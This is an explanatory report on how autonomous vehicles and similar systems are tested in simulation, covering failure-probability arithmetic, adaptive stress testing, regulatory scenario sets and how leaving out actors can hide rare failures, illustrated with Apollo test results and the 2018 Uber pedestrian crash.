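# Simplified simulation scenarios and the rare failures they can hide

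## How is an autonomous system tested in simulation?

Safety validation means checking that a system operates safely in the conditions where people will use it. For autonomous cars, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and software agents, engineers do much of this checking in simulation. They connect the system, called the *system under test*, to a computer model of its surroundings, let the two interact for a limited time, and check whether anything went wrong. The other participants in the simulation, such as pedestrians, drivers or a second aircraft, are called the *other actors*. A *scenario* consists of a setting, a starting state and the rules for how the other actors may behave. Testers usually simplify their scenarios by including few other actors and allowing each only a few actions, which can leave out the combination of events in which the system fails.

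According to Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, engineers consider a system safe if an adequate search has found no failure or if the estimated probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. Both the search and the estimate depend on what the simulation contains.

### Why road testing is not enough

Driving on real roads would seem to give more direct evidence. The difficulty is that serious failures are rare per mile, so a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before its record means much. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far. Their benchmark was the American death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has probability R of getting through any one mile without a failure, it gets through n miles with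 probability Rⁿ. To claim that reliability with confidence C, a developer therefore needs

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a failure. For 95% confidence the answer is 275 million miles without one death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That is the best case, since it assumes a perfect record. If fatal crashes occur, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles (400 years) to estimate its death rate to within 20%, and 11 billion miles (about 500 years) to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers.

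Ten years ago, Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement in the rate of injuries, which are much more common than deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since passed that distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By its own figures, it has had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It is still far short of the billions of miles needed to show an improvement in deaths, and its published comparison counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury.

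Road miles also come too late to help decide whether to deploy a system. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out that a newly deployed technology has no record on the road, so any estimate of its safety rests on testing alone. After each change to the system, it takes many millions more miles to confirm statistically that it has helped. Simulation lets engineers test a version before anyone rides in it and put a pedestrian in front of the car as often as they like.

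### One run, step by step

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a scenario small enough to follow by hand. A car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour (11.2 m/s) on a two-lane road with no other traffic, while a pedestrian crosses. The driving software is a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that holds a car at a desired speed and at a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead. They changed it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, which makes the car stop at the crosswalk. The software does not respond to anyone who has not yet left the curb. They knew this was unsafe but kept it to see whether their method would find failures.

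A run of this scenario goes as follows.

1. **Starting state.** In one version the pedestrian begins four meters from the center of the near lane and walks toward it at 1.4 m/s. At that pace the walk takes about 2.9 seconds, during which the car, if it does not brake, covers 32 meters.
2. **Disturbance.** The environment makes its choice for this time step, which here consists of six numbers. Two are the components of the pedestrian's acceleration. The other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The word *disturbance* covers all six, the human behavior and the sensor faults alike.
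3. **Reaction of the system under test.** The simulator moves the pedestrian and adds the errors to the true position and velocity. A tracker, which is a filter that smooths successive measurements, turns the result into an estimate. The driving software computes an acceleration from this estimate and has no access to the true values.
4. **Next state.** The simulator moves the car accordingly. The new positions and velocities are the state from which the next step begins.
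5. **Check for failure.** If the car has hit the pedestrian, the run ends as a failure. If the permitted number of steps has run out, it ends without one. Otherwise the simulator returns to the second step.

The *time horizon* is the maximum number of steps allowed in a run. Koren and colleagues tried 50, 75 and 100 steps and found that only 100 was long enough to cover the whole encounter. If the horizon is too short, a run can end before the collision and be mistaken for a safe one.

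Testers also have to define failure exactly and in advance. In the crosswalk scenario, any collision counts as a failure. For aircraft, Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two planes must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and disturbances in one run. The disturbances are the only source of randomness in this simulator, so starting from the same state and applying the same disturbances reproduces the run. An engineer who has found a collision can replay it, change the software and see whether the collision still happens.

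### How probable is a trajectory?

The *disturbance model* assigns a probability to each possible disturbance, since some are much more likely than others. Engineers build it from expert knowledge or fit it to data. Koren and colleagues chose a normal distribution (the bell curve) centered on zero for each of the six numbers, so on average the pedestrian holds course and the sensors read correctly. They gave lateral acceleration a variance of 0.01, and longitudinal acceleration and sensor noise a variance of 0.1. They acknowledged that this model is crude, because a real pedestrian's behavior may depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

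Write xₜ for the disturbance at step t and sₜ for the state in which it occurs. If the disturbance depends on the past only through the current state, then for a given starting state the probability of a trajectory of n steps is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

(For continuous quantities such as acceleration these are strictly probability densities, but they multiply in the same way.)

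Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, several small accelerations can be more probable than one large one. If a pedestrian accelerates at 1 m/s² for a single step, with a variance of 0.1, that step is e⁻⁵ times as probable as one without acceleration, or about 0.7%. Accelerating at 0.1 m/s² for ten steps adds the same speed in total, but each step is about 0.95 times as probable as one without acceleration, and the product over ten steps is 0.61. The gradual acceleration is therefore about 90 times more probable than the sudden one. A tester who considers only people leaping into the road may well overlook the more likely way for the car to hit someone.

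### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks. They use the same simulator but answer different questions.

*Falsification* is the search for any trajectory in which the system fails. For the crosswalk, this means checking whether the car can ever hit the pedestrian. One example, however unlikely, is enough to show that it can, and the tester does not need a disturbance model to find one. This makes falsification useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought of.

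In the second task, testers look for the *most likely failure*, the failing trajectory with the highest probability under the disturbance model. They want to know how the car would most plausibly hit the pedestrian. Formally, they maximize p(x₁, …, xₙ) over trajectories that end in a collision.

The third task is to estimate the *failure probability*, which is the sum of the probabilities of all failing trajectories (or an integral, if disturbances are continuous). A body that has to certify the system will want to know how often the car would hit someone.

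The most likely failure may account for only a small part of a system's total failure probability. Suppose that one failing trajectory has a probability of four in a million, and a thousand others have a probability of one in ten million each. Together, the others add up to a hundred in a million, so an engineer who fixes only the most likely failure removes about 4% of the risk. Both the most likely failure and the total probability also depend on the disturbance model, and a better search will not correct that model if it is wrong about pedestrians.

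The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a tester draws the disturbances at random from the disturbance model, runs the simulation many times, and uses the fraction of runs that fail as the estimate. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic applies here too, with runs in place of miles. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure. Simulated runs are much cheaper than miles on the road, but each takes computing time, and a detailed simulator can be slow. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to steer the simulation toward failures. In this report, the *solver* is the algorithm that steers the simulation by choosing the disturbances.

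### Testing a black box

In *black-box* testing, a solver feeds disturbances into the simulation and observes what happens, without using the code or mathematics inside the driving software. The simulator of Koren and colleagues gives the solver three commands: reset the run, advance it by one step with a given disturbance, and report whether the run is over. Each step returns its probability and whether a failure has occurred. If the solver has no access to the simulator's state, it can use the list of disturbances so far instead, because that list determines the state.

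The alternative is *white-box* analysis, in which engineers reason about the system's internals. Its most ambitious form is formal verification, a mathematical proof that no disturbance can make the system fail. Engineers have produced such proofs for small neural networks, but modern autonomous systems often contain networks with millions or billions of parameters, which Corso and colleagues note are generally too large. White-box analysis also faces a commercial obstacle, since a company may not want to show outsiders how its product works, as the Stanford AI Lab mentions in an introduction to the field.

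Black-box testing cannot prove that a system is safe. A solver that finds no collision may have missed the scenarios that cause one. Further searching raises confidence, but the Stanford AI Lab describes it as an open problem how confident a tester can be when a search finds no failures.

### Choosing disturbances one after another

Many solvers treat the choice of disturbances as a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of decisions made in sequence. At each step, a decision-maker takes an action a in the current state s. The process then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the decision-maker receives a reward R(s, a). The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with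 later rewards discounted. The decision-maker in robotics is normally the robot, but in safety validation it is the solver, and its actions are the disturbances. The car and its driving software are part of the process that determines the next state. One of the solvers that Koren and colleagues tried took the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car as its state, and chose the six numbers of the disturbance as its action. The tester sets a higher reward for a collision than for a safe crossing and, if the task is to find the most likely failure, adds a penalty for improbable disturbances.

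*Reinforcement learning* methods find a good policy by trial and error. The solver plays through many runs, records the rewards, and shifts its policy toward the choices that brought higher rewards. At first its disturbances are close to random, and the car mostly stops in time. Runs that end with the car nearer to the pedestrian can receive a smaller penalty, and over many rounds the solver learns which movements and sensor errors lead to a collision. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, which helps when there are too many states to list. Many of these methods work with a black box because they only need to reset the simulator and step it forward. Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to the crosswalk, relies on them. According to Corso and colleagues, reinforcement learning can require a great many runs, and the training is complicated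 and sometimes brittle.

Even in the crosswalk scenario, a solver has many possible trajectories to search. Each trajectory has six numbers at each of 100 steps, or 600 in total, and a second pedestrian doubles that to 1,200. If each number could take only three values, the scenario with one pedestrian would still allow 3⁶⁰⁰ trajectories, a 287-digit number.

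## What is left out of simulated scenarios, and why?

Testers usually simplify a scenario before searching it for failures, because even one pedestrian can follow far more trajectories than a computer can simulate. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) describe the common approach as limiting the number of "non-agent actors", meaning everyone except the system under test, and the range of actions they can take. They warn that this may remove the complexity needed to find rare but important failures.

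They don't say how many testers work this way, but other researchers describe the field similarly. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), write that many existing methods can handle only short segments of driving with few moving objects. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer also use small examples to present their own method, one with a single pedestrian and another with two or three aircraft. Their pedestrian can walk in any direction, however, so that scenario limits the number of actors but not their movements.

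### What testers restrict

The simplest restriction is on the number of actors. The aircraft example concerns ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid each other when their planes come close. Two or three aircraft may be enough to represent most encounters in the air, but a simulation of a city street would need more actors, because a car there can have a dozen road users within its braking distance.

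Testers also restrict how the actors move. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) describe a "naive approach" in which the pedestrian always crosses in a straight line and the tester runs the simulation thousands of times at different walking speeds. Once the starting positions are fixed, only the walking speed varies. In their own version, the solver chooses six numbers at each of up to 50 steps, for a maximum of 300. If each number can take ten values, testing every combination takes ten runs for the straight-line pedestrian and 10³⁰⁰ for the free one. Koren and Kochenderfer argue that restricting the pedestrian to a straight line compromises safety, because a real pedestrian could take a path that leads into a sensor's blind spot or provokes the car into unsafe behavior.

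Many simulated actors do not react to the system under test. A scripted actor follows a plan the tester wrote in advance, and a replayed actor repeats a movement recorded on a real road. Replay becomes misleading once the software does something the recorded car did not. Suppose the recorded car drove through a junction at 30 miles per hour, but the new software brakes there. The car behind keeps to the recording and hits it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Replay can also hide a collision, because a driver who gave way in the recording will give way again however aggressively the new software drives. The ACAS X simulator avoids this problem by including a model of how pilots respond. In one of the failures found with it, the pilots' responses to the system's instructions brought two aircraft too close together.

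Another simplification is to treat events as independent, so that the probability of two things happening together is the product of their separate probabilities. In the crosswalk's disturbance model, for example, a measurement error at one step does not make an error at the next any more likely. Liu and Feng point out that misclassifying an object in a single camera frame may matter little, while doing so in a run of frames can be dangerous. Assuming independence can make such a run seem much less likely than it is. If a camera misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames and the frames are independent, it misses ten in a row with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If each miss instead makes the next one 90% likely, perhaps because of glare, the probability is about 0.4%.

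People's actions also affect each other. Pedestrians follow each other into the road, and a driver who brakes hard makes the next driver brake too. A disturbance model that multiplies the probabilities of these actions as if they were independent will treat the combinations as much rarer than they are.

Finally, testers keep simulated runs short. In Koren and Kochenderfer's version of the crosswalk, the car starts between 26 and 44 meters away and the run ends after at most 50 steps, which covers one approach to one crosswalk. On an ordinary city trip, a car meets many road users, on different kinds of road and in changing light and weather. A short run also leaves out whatever happened earlier, such as a truck that forced the car into the wrong lane a minute before.

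Leaving something out of a simulation is not a simplification in this sense if the system is not designed to encounter it. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and concluded that the number of scenarios an automated car may encounter is "virtually infinite". Companies that deploy such cars most often respond by limiting the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. If a car drives only on highways that pedestrians cannot enter, its testers can reasonably leave pedestrians out. This reasoning does not justify leaving the second pedestrian out of a simulated crosswalk if the car will drive in cities.

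Deciding what to exclude is harder for behavior than for places. Zhang and colleagues say that a system should tolerate some misbehavior by other road users, and that its operational design domain should include this misbehavior. But they know of no method for defining such a domain completely. A tester who excludes pedestrians who turn back halfway across the road is therefore making a judgment that no settled rule can check.

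### Scenario sets in regulations and standards

Regulators have written some of these restrictions into their tests. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on a highway while a human stays ready to take over. Its guidance on critical traffic situations is built around three scenarios:

- In a *cut-in*, a vehicle from the next lane moves into the space in front of the car.
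- In a *cut-out*, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one.
- In a *braking* scenario, the vehicle ahead slows down sharply.

Each scenario in the set lasts a few seconds and needs only one or two other vehicles. A few numbers describe it, such as the speeds, the gaps and how fast the other vehicle moves sideways. A tester can vary these numbers finely and cover the whole range, but the set does not require combinations such as simultaneous cut-ins from the left and right.

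Euro NCAP, the European program that gives new cars safety ratings, uses similarly simplified scenarios on a test track. In its pedestrian tests, a dummy crosses the car's path in a straight line at a set speed, timed so that the car will hit it unless the car brakes or steers away. The dummy does not hesitate, turn back or react to the car. A simple, identical test for every model makes sense here because the tests rate the emergency braking of cars that people drive, which is a narrower task than judging a driverless car.

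Other rules specify which scenarios or tools to use. The European Union's type-approval rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, set the parameters of the relevant traffic scenarios and the criteria for assessing simulation results. A separate UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, also on EUR-Lex, has one annex of physical tests and another on judging whether a simulation is credible. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes a scenario-based framework for evaluating safety during development. It applies only to limited-access highways and does not address misuse or cybersecurity.

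### What the UN rules of 2026 ask of simulation

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations consist of two legal texts with the same technical content. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries voted separately under treaties from 1958 and 1998. Under the 1958 treaty, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition.

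Neither text has yet changed what most manufacturers must do. Under the 1958 treaty, a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30 gives member countries six months to object. If more than a fifth object, the regulation fails; otherwise it enters into force at the end of January 2027. Under the 1998 treaty, the vote establishes the regulation, but each country must then decide how to bring it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety agency, explains that a country may decline if it gives the forum its reason in writing.

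The new rules take a different approach from Regulation 157, which remains in place as a separate instrument. They do not prescribe fixed test procedures, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Instead, a manufacturer must show in a *safety case* that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

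GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed global regulation, lists three kinds of validation: virtual testing, track testing and real-world testing. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria. These requirements do not specify how many actors a scenario should have. A simulator can reproduce a car's braking distance to within a few centimeters even if none of its scenarios has two pedestrians in front of the car.

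Several proposals made during the drafting addressed this gap more directly. SAE, an engineering standards body, suggested in April 2026 that an approval authority should be able to identify scenarios missing from a manufacturer's tests and ask for evidence on them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Another proposal, made two weeks before the vote, would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The European Commission proposed adding an explanation of how authorities choose scenarios for their own confirmatory tests, which may be virtual if the tools are suitable. The effect of such powers will depend largely on how authorities use them. A draft guidance document on interpreting the rules and on the evidence manufacturers should provide was due to go before the UN working party in September 2026.

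Standardized test scenarios are likely to survive in national rules, even though the global rules leave the choice to manufacturers. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that by June China had finished drafting a binding national standard that introduces such scenarios, and that the standard was going through approval.

### Why testers accept the restrictions

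Simple scenarios make tests easier to repeat. When engineers compare two versions of their software, they want everything else to stay the same. If the other simulated drivers follow a script, engineers can attribute a different result to the software, but drivers that react may behave differently with the new version than with the old one. An authority that has to treat several manufacturers equally has the same concern.

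But a scenario does not have to be small to be repeatable. By replaying the disturbances, an engineer can reproduce a run with fifty vehicles as exactly as a run with one. If the actors are reactive, however, the engineer cannot hold their behavior constant while the software changes.

Simple scenarios also make it easier to say who was at fault. In a cut-in, the tester knows the speeds and the gap, and can calculate whether prompt braking would have prevented the collision. Regulation 157's guidance does this with a model of a skilled, attentive human driver, who reacts after a set delay and then brakes. If this driver would have avoided the crash, the automated system should avoid it too. When five vehicles are reacting to each other, the cause of a collision may lie several maneuvers earlier, and more than one driver may be at fault. Being able to assign fault is an advantage in a pass-or-fail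 test, but it is a weaker reason to leave complex crashes out of a search for failures, since an engineer would still want to know about them.

Engineers also keep scenarios simple so that they can reproduce them on a test track. They need physical tests to check that the simulator models things such as tire grip and sensor range correctly. One dummy or remotely driven car is manageable, but five vehicles that must each be in position at the right fraction of a second are hard to coordinate, and a mistake could be dangerous. However, a track test checks the simulator only for the conditions it includes. If engineers compare a simulator with tests of one pedestrian in the open, they learn little about how well it models a pedestrian hidden from the camera by another.

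The remaining reason is cost, and it is the hardest to avoid.

### How the cost grows with each vehicle

Researchers have used a simulated T-junction to test a method for breaking traffic scenes into smaller ones. They describe each vehicle by one of 900 *discretized* states, dividing continuous quantities such as position and speed into a limited number of values. At each time step, each vehicle other than the system under test can undergo one of 7 disturbances.

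A joint state specifies the state of every vehicle at once. With 900 states per vehicle, two vehicles have 900² = 810,000 joint states, and five have 900⁵, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴. Disturbances also multiply. If four of the five vehicles can be disturbed, there are 7⁴ = 2,401 joint disturbances at every step.

An exhaustive method has to consider each joint disturbance in each joint state. The table below shows how long this would take at an illustrative speed of one million state-disturbance pairs per second.

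| Vehicles, including the system under test | Joint states | Joint disturbances per step | Pairs to consider | Time at a million pairs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 810,000 | 7 | 5.7 million | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 729 million | 49 | 36 billion | 10 hours |
| 4 | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | 343 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 7 years |
| 5 | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2,401 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 45,000 years |

Each additional vehicle multiplies the work by 900 × 7 = 6,300. A computer a thousand times faster would not make up for even one more vehicle. Storing one eight-byte number for every joint state takes about 6.5 megabytes with two vehicles and 4.7 million gigabytes with five, so memory runs out as well.

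These figures are for a method that examines every joint state. For any such method, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, but the exact numbers depend on how coarsely the researchers divide positions and speeds. With 90 states per vehicle instead of 900, five vehicles would have about 5.9 billion joint states, which a computer could store. In some cases, however, the simulator could no longer distinguish a near miss from a collision.

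A tester can also avoid the table by using Monte Carlo simulation, which does not list the possible states. For a given number of runs, its accuracy depends on the probability of failure, not on the number of variables in the scenario. Simulating five vehicles instead of two makes each run somewhat slower, but not billions of times slower. The difficulty is that nearly all the runs end safely.

### How many runs does a rare failure take?

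Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the first failure comes on run k is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p, since k − 1 safe runs must come before it. The average value of k is 1/p. If one run in a million fails, a tester therefore needs a million runs on average to see a single failure, and has a 37% chance of seeing none in that many.

If no run fails, the tester can still put an upper limit on p. Kalra and Paddock's formula for failure-free miles applies to runs as well, with 1 − p as the probability of getting through each one safely. At 95% confidence it becomes

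n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, this gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the probability of failure per run is below 3 in 10,000. A fleet that encounters the same situation a million times a day could still have up to 300 failures daily.

Estimating p takes many more runs than putting an upper bound on it. The estimate's relative uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of failures observed. To get within 20% of the true value with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 96 failures, which takes about 96/p runs.

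*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives the crash rate of average American drivers as about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or one crash in roughly 530,000 miles. If an automated car is exactly this safe and a tester divides its driving into simulated segments of 100 meters, there will be one crash in 8.5 million segments on average. Estimating the crash rate to within 20% would take about 810 million segments. If each segment took one second to simulate, a thousand computers would need a little over nine days, and the tester would have to repeat the run after every significant change to the software. Deaths occur about once per 100 million miles, so the first would take 1.6 billion segments on average.

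A detailed simulator that renders camera images may need far more than a second for each segment, so the tester is tempted to simplify the scenario to save time. The 3/n limit on the failure rate then applies only to the simplified scenario. Ten million safe runs with a pedestrian who always walks in a straight line are strong evidence of safety around such pedestrians, but they don't test what happens when a pedestrian swerves.

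### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng use the term *curse of rarity* for the problem of learning from data that contain very few important events. They distinguish it from the *curse of dimensionality*, the mathematician Richard Bellman's term for problems whose difficulty grows with the number of variables.

The T-junction table shows the curse of dimensionality. Adding variables expands the space of possibilities so quickly that any fixed amount of data covers less and less of it. Liu and Feng give the example of finding the maximum of a function of d variables to within an error ε, knowing only that the function does not change too abruptly. Checking a grid of points takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ evaluations. With an error of 0.1, that is about a hundred for two variables and ten billion for ten.

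Rarity is a different problem and can occur with a single variable. If a machine fails once in a million uses, a record of a thousand uses will probably contain no failures, however simple the machine is. A problem can also have many dimensions without the events that matter being rare. The board game Go has an enormous number of positions (Liu and Feng cite 10³⁶⁰), yet deep reinforcement learning has mastered it, partly because every game ends in a win or a loss and so provides something to learn from, whereas most simulated drives end without incident.

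Liu and Feng describe mathematically how rarity affects learning. Training a neural network usually involves estimating a *gradient*, which indicates how to change the network's parameters to improve its performance. The estimate is an average over a batch of examples. Suppose that a fraction ρ of examples are safety-critical and that the rest contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Individually, these ordinary examples still push the parameters in various directions, and the pushes cancel out only over a very large number of examples.

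One could then, in principle, set the contribution of every ordinary example to zero and count only the critical ones. The average would still be correct, because the discarded contributions sum to zero in expectation. But its variance, which measures how much the estimate fluctuates from batch to batch, would be much lower. Liu and Feng prove that, under their assumptions,

variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the critical ones

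In their later version, they define the rarity r as −log₁₀ ρ, so the factor becomes 10ʳ. If one example in a million is critical, r is 6 and the ordinary estimate has at least a million times the variance. A batch of a thousand examples then has only a 0.1% chance of containing a critical one, and in all other batches the network is adjusting to noise.

The result depends on the assumptions that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average and that the typical size of an example's contribution is the same whether or not it is critical. Liu and Feng say that they made these assumptions mainly to simplify the analysis, and that the second is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. The exact factor of 1/ρ is therefore best treated as an idealization. Engineers also cannot simply discard the ordinary examples, because it is hard to tell in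 advance which examples matter. Liu and Feng argue, for instance, that training a car to avoid crashes requires keeping near misses as well as crashes, because the network needs examples of successful avoidance.

Rare cases are a problem for a car's software as well as for the solver that tests it. Liu and Feng report that in object recognition, safety-critical cases are often outnumbered by more than a million to one, while existing methods for correcting such imbalances usually work for ratios below a thousand to one. The problem also grows as systems improve, because if engineers halve a car's crash rate, they need to simulate twice as much driving to find the next crash.

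The curses of rarity and dimensionality each have known remedies, but each curse makes the other's remedies less effective. The usual remedy for rarity is *importance sampling*, in which a tester draws dangerous disturbances more often than they occur in reality, then gives them less weight to correct for this. Liu and Feng note that the variance of this method can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most tests that use it have been limited to simple scenarios. The usual remedy for high dimensionality is deep learning, which can find useful patterns among thousands of variables but needs informative examples, and rare failures supply very few.

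Simplifying a scenario reduces the number of variables enough to make importance sampling, or even an exhaustive search, practical. However, it gives zero probability to every failure that requires the actors left out, and it does not necessarily make the remaining failures more common.

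## Which failures disappear when actors or actions are left out?

Let S be the set of trajectories that a simplified simulator can produce, and F the set of trajectories in which the system fails. Every real encounter lies either inside S or outside it, so the failure probability has two parts:

P(F) = P(F and S) + P(F and not S)

Each part depends on how often such encounters occur and how often the system fails in them:

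P(F) = P(S) × P(F | S) + P(not S) × P(F | not S)

Here P(F | S) is the probability of failure given that the encounter lies inside S. It is the only one of these quantities that a tester can estimate by running the simplified simulator. The results would be the same whether the system handled every encounter outside S or crashed in all of them.

Taken literally, S would be tiny, because no real pedestrian walks in a perfectly straight line. It makes more sense to include a real encounter in S if the simulator can produce one similar enough that the system succeeds or fails in the same way. The formula also assumes that the tester draws encounters inside S in their real proportions. Otherwise the estimate of P(F | S) is wrong as well.

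### A worked example

Suppose S covers 99.9% of real encounters and the system fails in 10% of the rest. The probability of a failure outside S is then 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ per encounter.

The tester, unaware of this, runs the simplified simulator three million times without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate inside S is below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. If the tester reports this limit as the system's overall failure rate, the reported figure is too low by a factor of at least a hundred. For a fleet with a million such encounters a day, it implies at most one failure daily, but about a hundred would occur.

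More runs inside S would not help, because even three billion without a failure would lower the limit there to 10⁻⁹ but leave the 10⁻⁴ unchanged. A few runs from outside S would help a great deal, since one in ten would fail. If the system instead handled these encounters safely, 3,000 runs without a failure would show that it fails in fewer than one in a thousand of them, which adds less than 10⁻⁶ to the total.

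However, the tester has to know what lies outside S and roughly how often it happens. The tester can easily list what was removed on purpose, such as the second pedestrian, but the rest consists of situations that nobody thought of.

The 10% in this example is invented, but there are reasons to expect a system to fail more often outside S than inside it. Engineers fix the failures they find in testing, which lowers P(F | S) but may do little to prevent failures outside S. The same engineers may decide which events the software should handle and which the simulator should include, so an event they overlook can be missing from both. Some skills do carry over, and a car that brakes well for one pedestrian will usually brake for two. An engineer can reasonably believe this from knowing how the software works, but runs with one pedestrian, however many, are not evidence for it.

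A search for the most likely failure has the same limit. Koren and colleagues point out that finding this failure gives an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. If the solver searched only S, the bound applies only to failures inside S.

Failures can fall outside S in several ways, and both simulations and real crashes provide examples. The crashes show how the software behaved on the road, but not what its developer had simulated beforehand. They illustrate how a simplified test could miss a failure, but they don't prove that one did.

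### One vehicle hides another

Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese technology company Baidu, is open source, so outside researchers can test it. *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) tested version 6.0 on four simulated tasks: going straight or turning left at an intersection without traffic lights, and following or changing lanes on a four-lane road. It repeatedly altered the routes, positions and speeds of the other vehicles, keeping the variations that brought Apollo closer to a violation or made it drive in a new way. It found 16 kinds of violation, including eight kinds of collision.

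In one of these collisions, a vehicle partly hides another from Apollo's car. Apollo does not predict the hidden vehicle's motion correctly and hits it. A scenario with only one other vehicle could not produce this collision.

Adding the second vehicle makes the collision possible, but a tester may still not find it. Cheng and colleagues ran three other search methods for comparison, each for 240 hours across the same four tasks. Two of the three, including random testing, missed this collision.

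Cheng and colleagues bypassed Apollo's perception software and gave Apollo the true positions of the other vehicles. The fault therefore seems to lie in a later stage, such as predicting how the vehicles will move or planning a path around them, rather than in a camera's failure to see the hidden vehicle. A test with simulated sensors might have produced further errors.

*LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing From Non-Accident Traffic* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports related errors in Apollo 7.0. The researchers began with dashcam videos of ordinary, crash-free drives in San Francisco. An AI model that accepts both text and images turned each video into a simulated scenario, with Apollo in place of the human driver. A solver then varied the positions and speeds of the other road users, but not their maneuvers, to find versions in which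 Apollo drove differently from the human and violated a safety requirement.

They found ten kinds of violation. In one, Apollo's car is crossing an intersection while two vehicles approach side by side from the left. Apollo treats them as a single vehicle and so misses a change in one vehicle's behavior. In another, two vehicles cross the intersection one behind the other while Apollo's car waits to turn left. Apollo lets the first one pass, misjudges the distance and speed of the second, and turns into it. The human driver in the original video waited for both vehicles to pass.

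Tian and colleagues removed road users from the scenario one at a time and replayed it to see whether the violation still occurred. Six of the ten kinds of violation needed two other vehicles, and a seventh needed another vehicle and a pedestrian. If the simulator had allowed only one other road user, it could have produced only the remaining three kinds. These counts do not show how often each kind would happen in real traffic.

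### An actor does something the script rules out

A scenario can have enough actors and still hide a failure because they all behave too well. If every simulated driver turns the way they signal, the car never meets one who left a turn signal on by mistake. If simulated pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, the car never meets one who crosses elsewhere.

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records how the software classified her as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour.

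| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
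| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement.

Classifying the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough. The software predicted paths partly by assigning each object a goal, such as following its lane, and the possible goals didn't include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted her crossing from her observed movement, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

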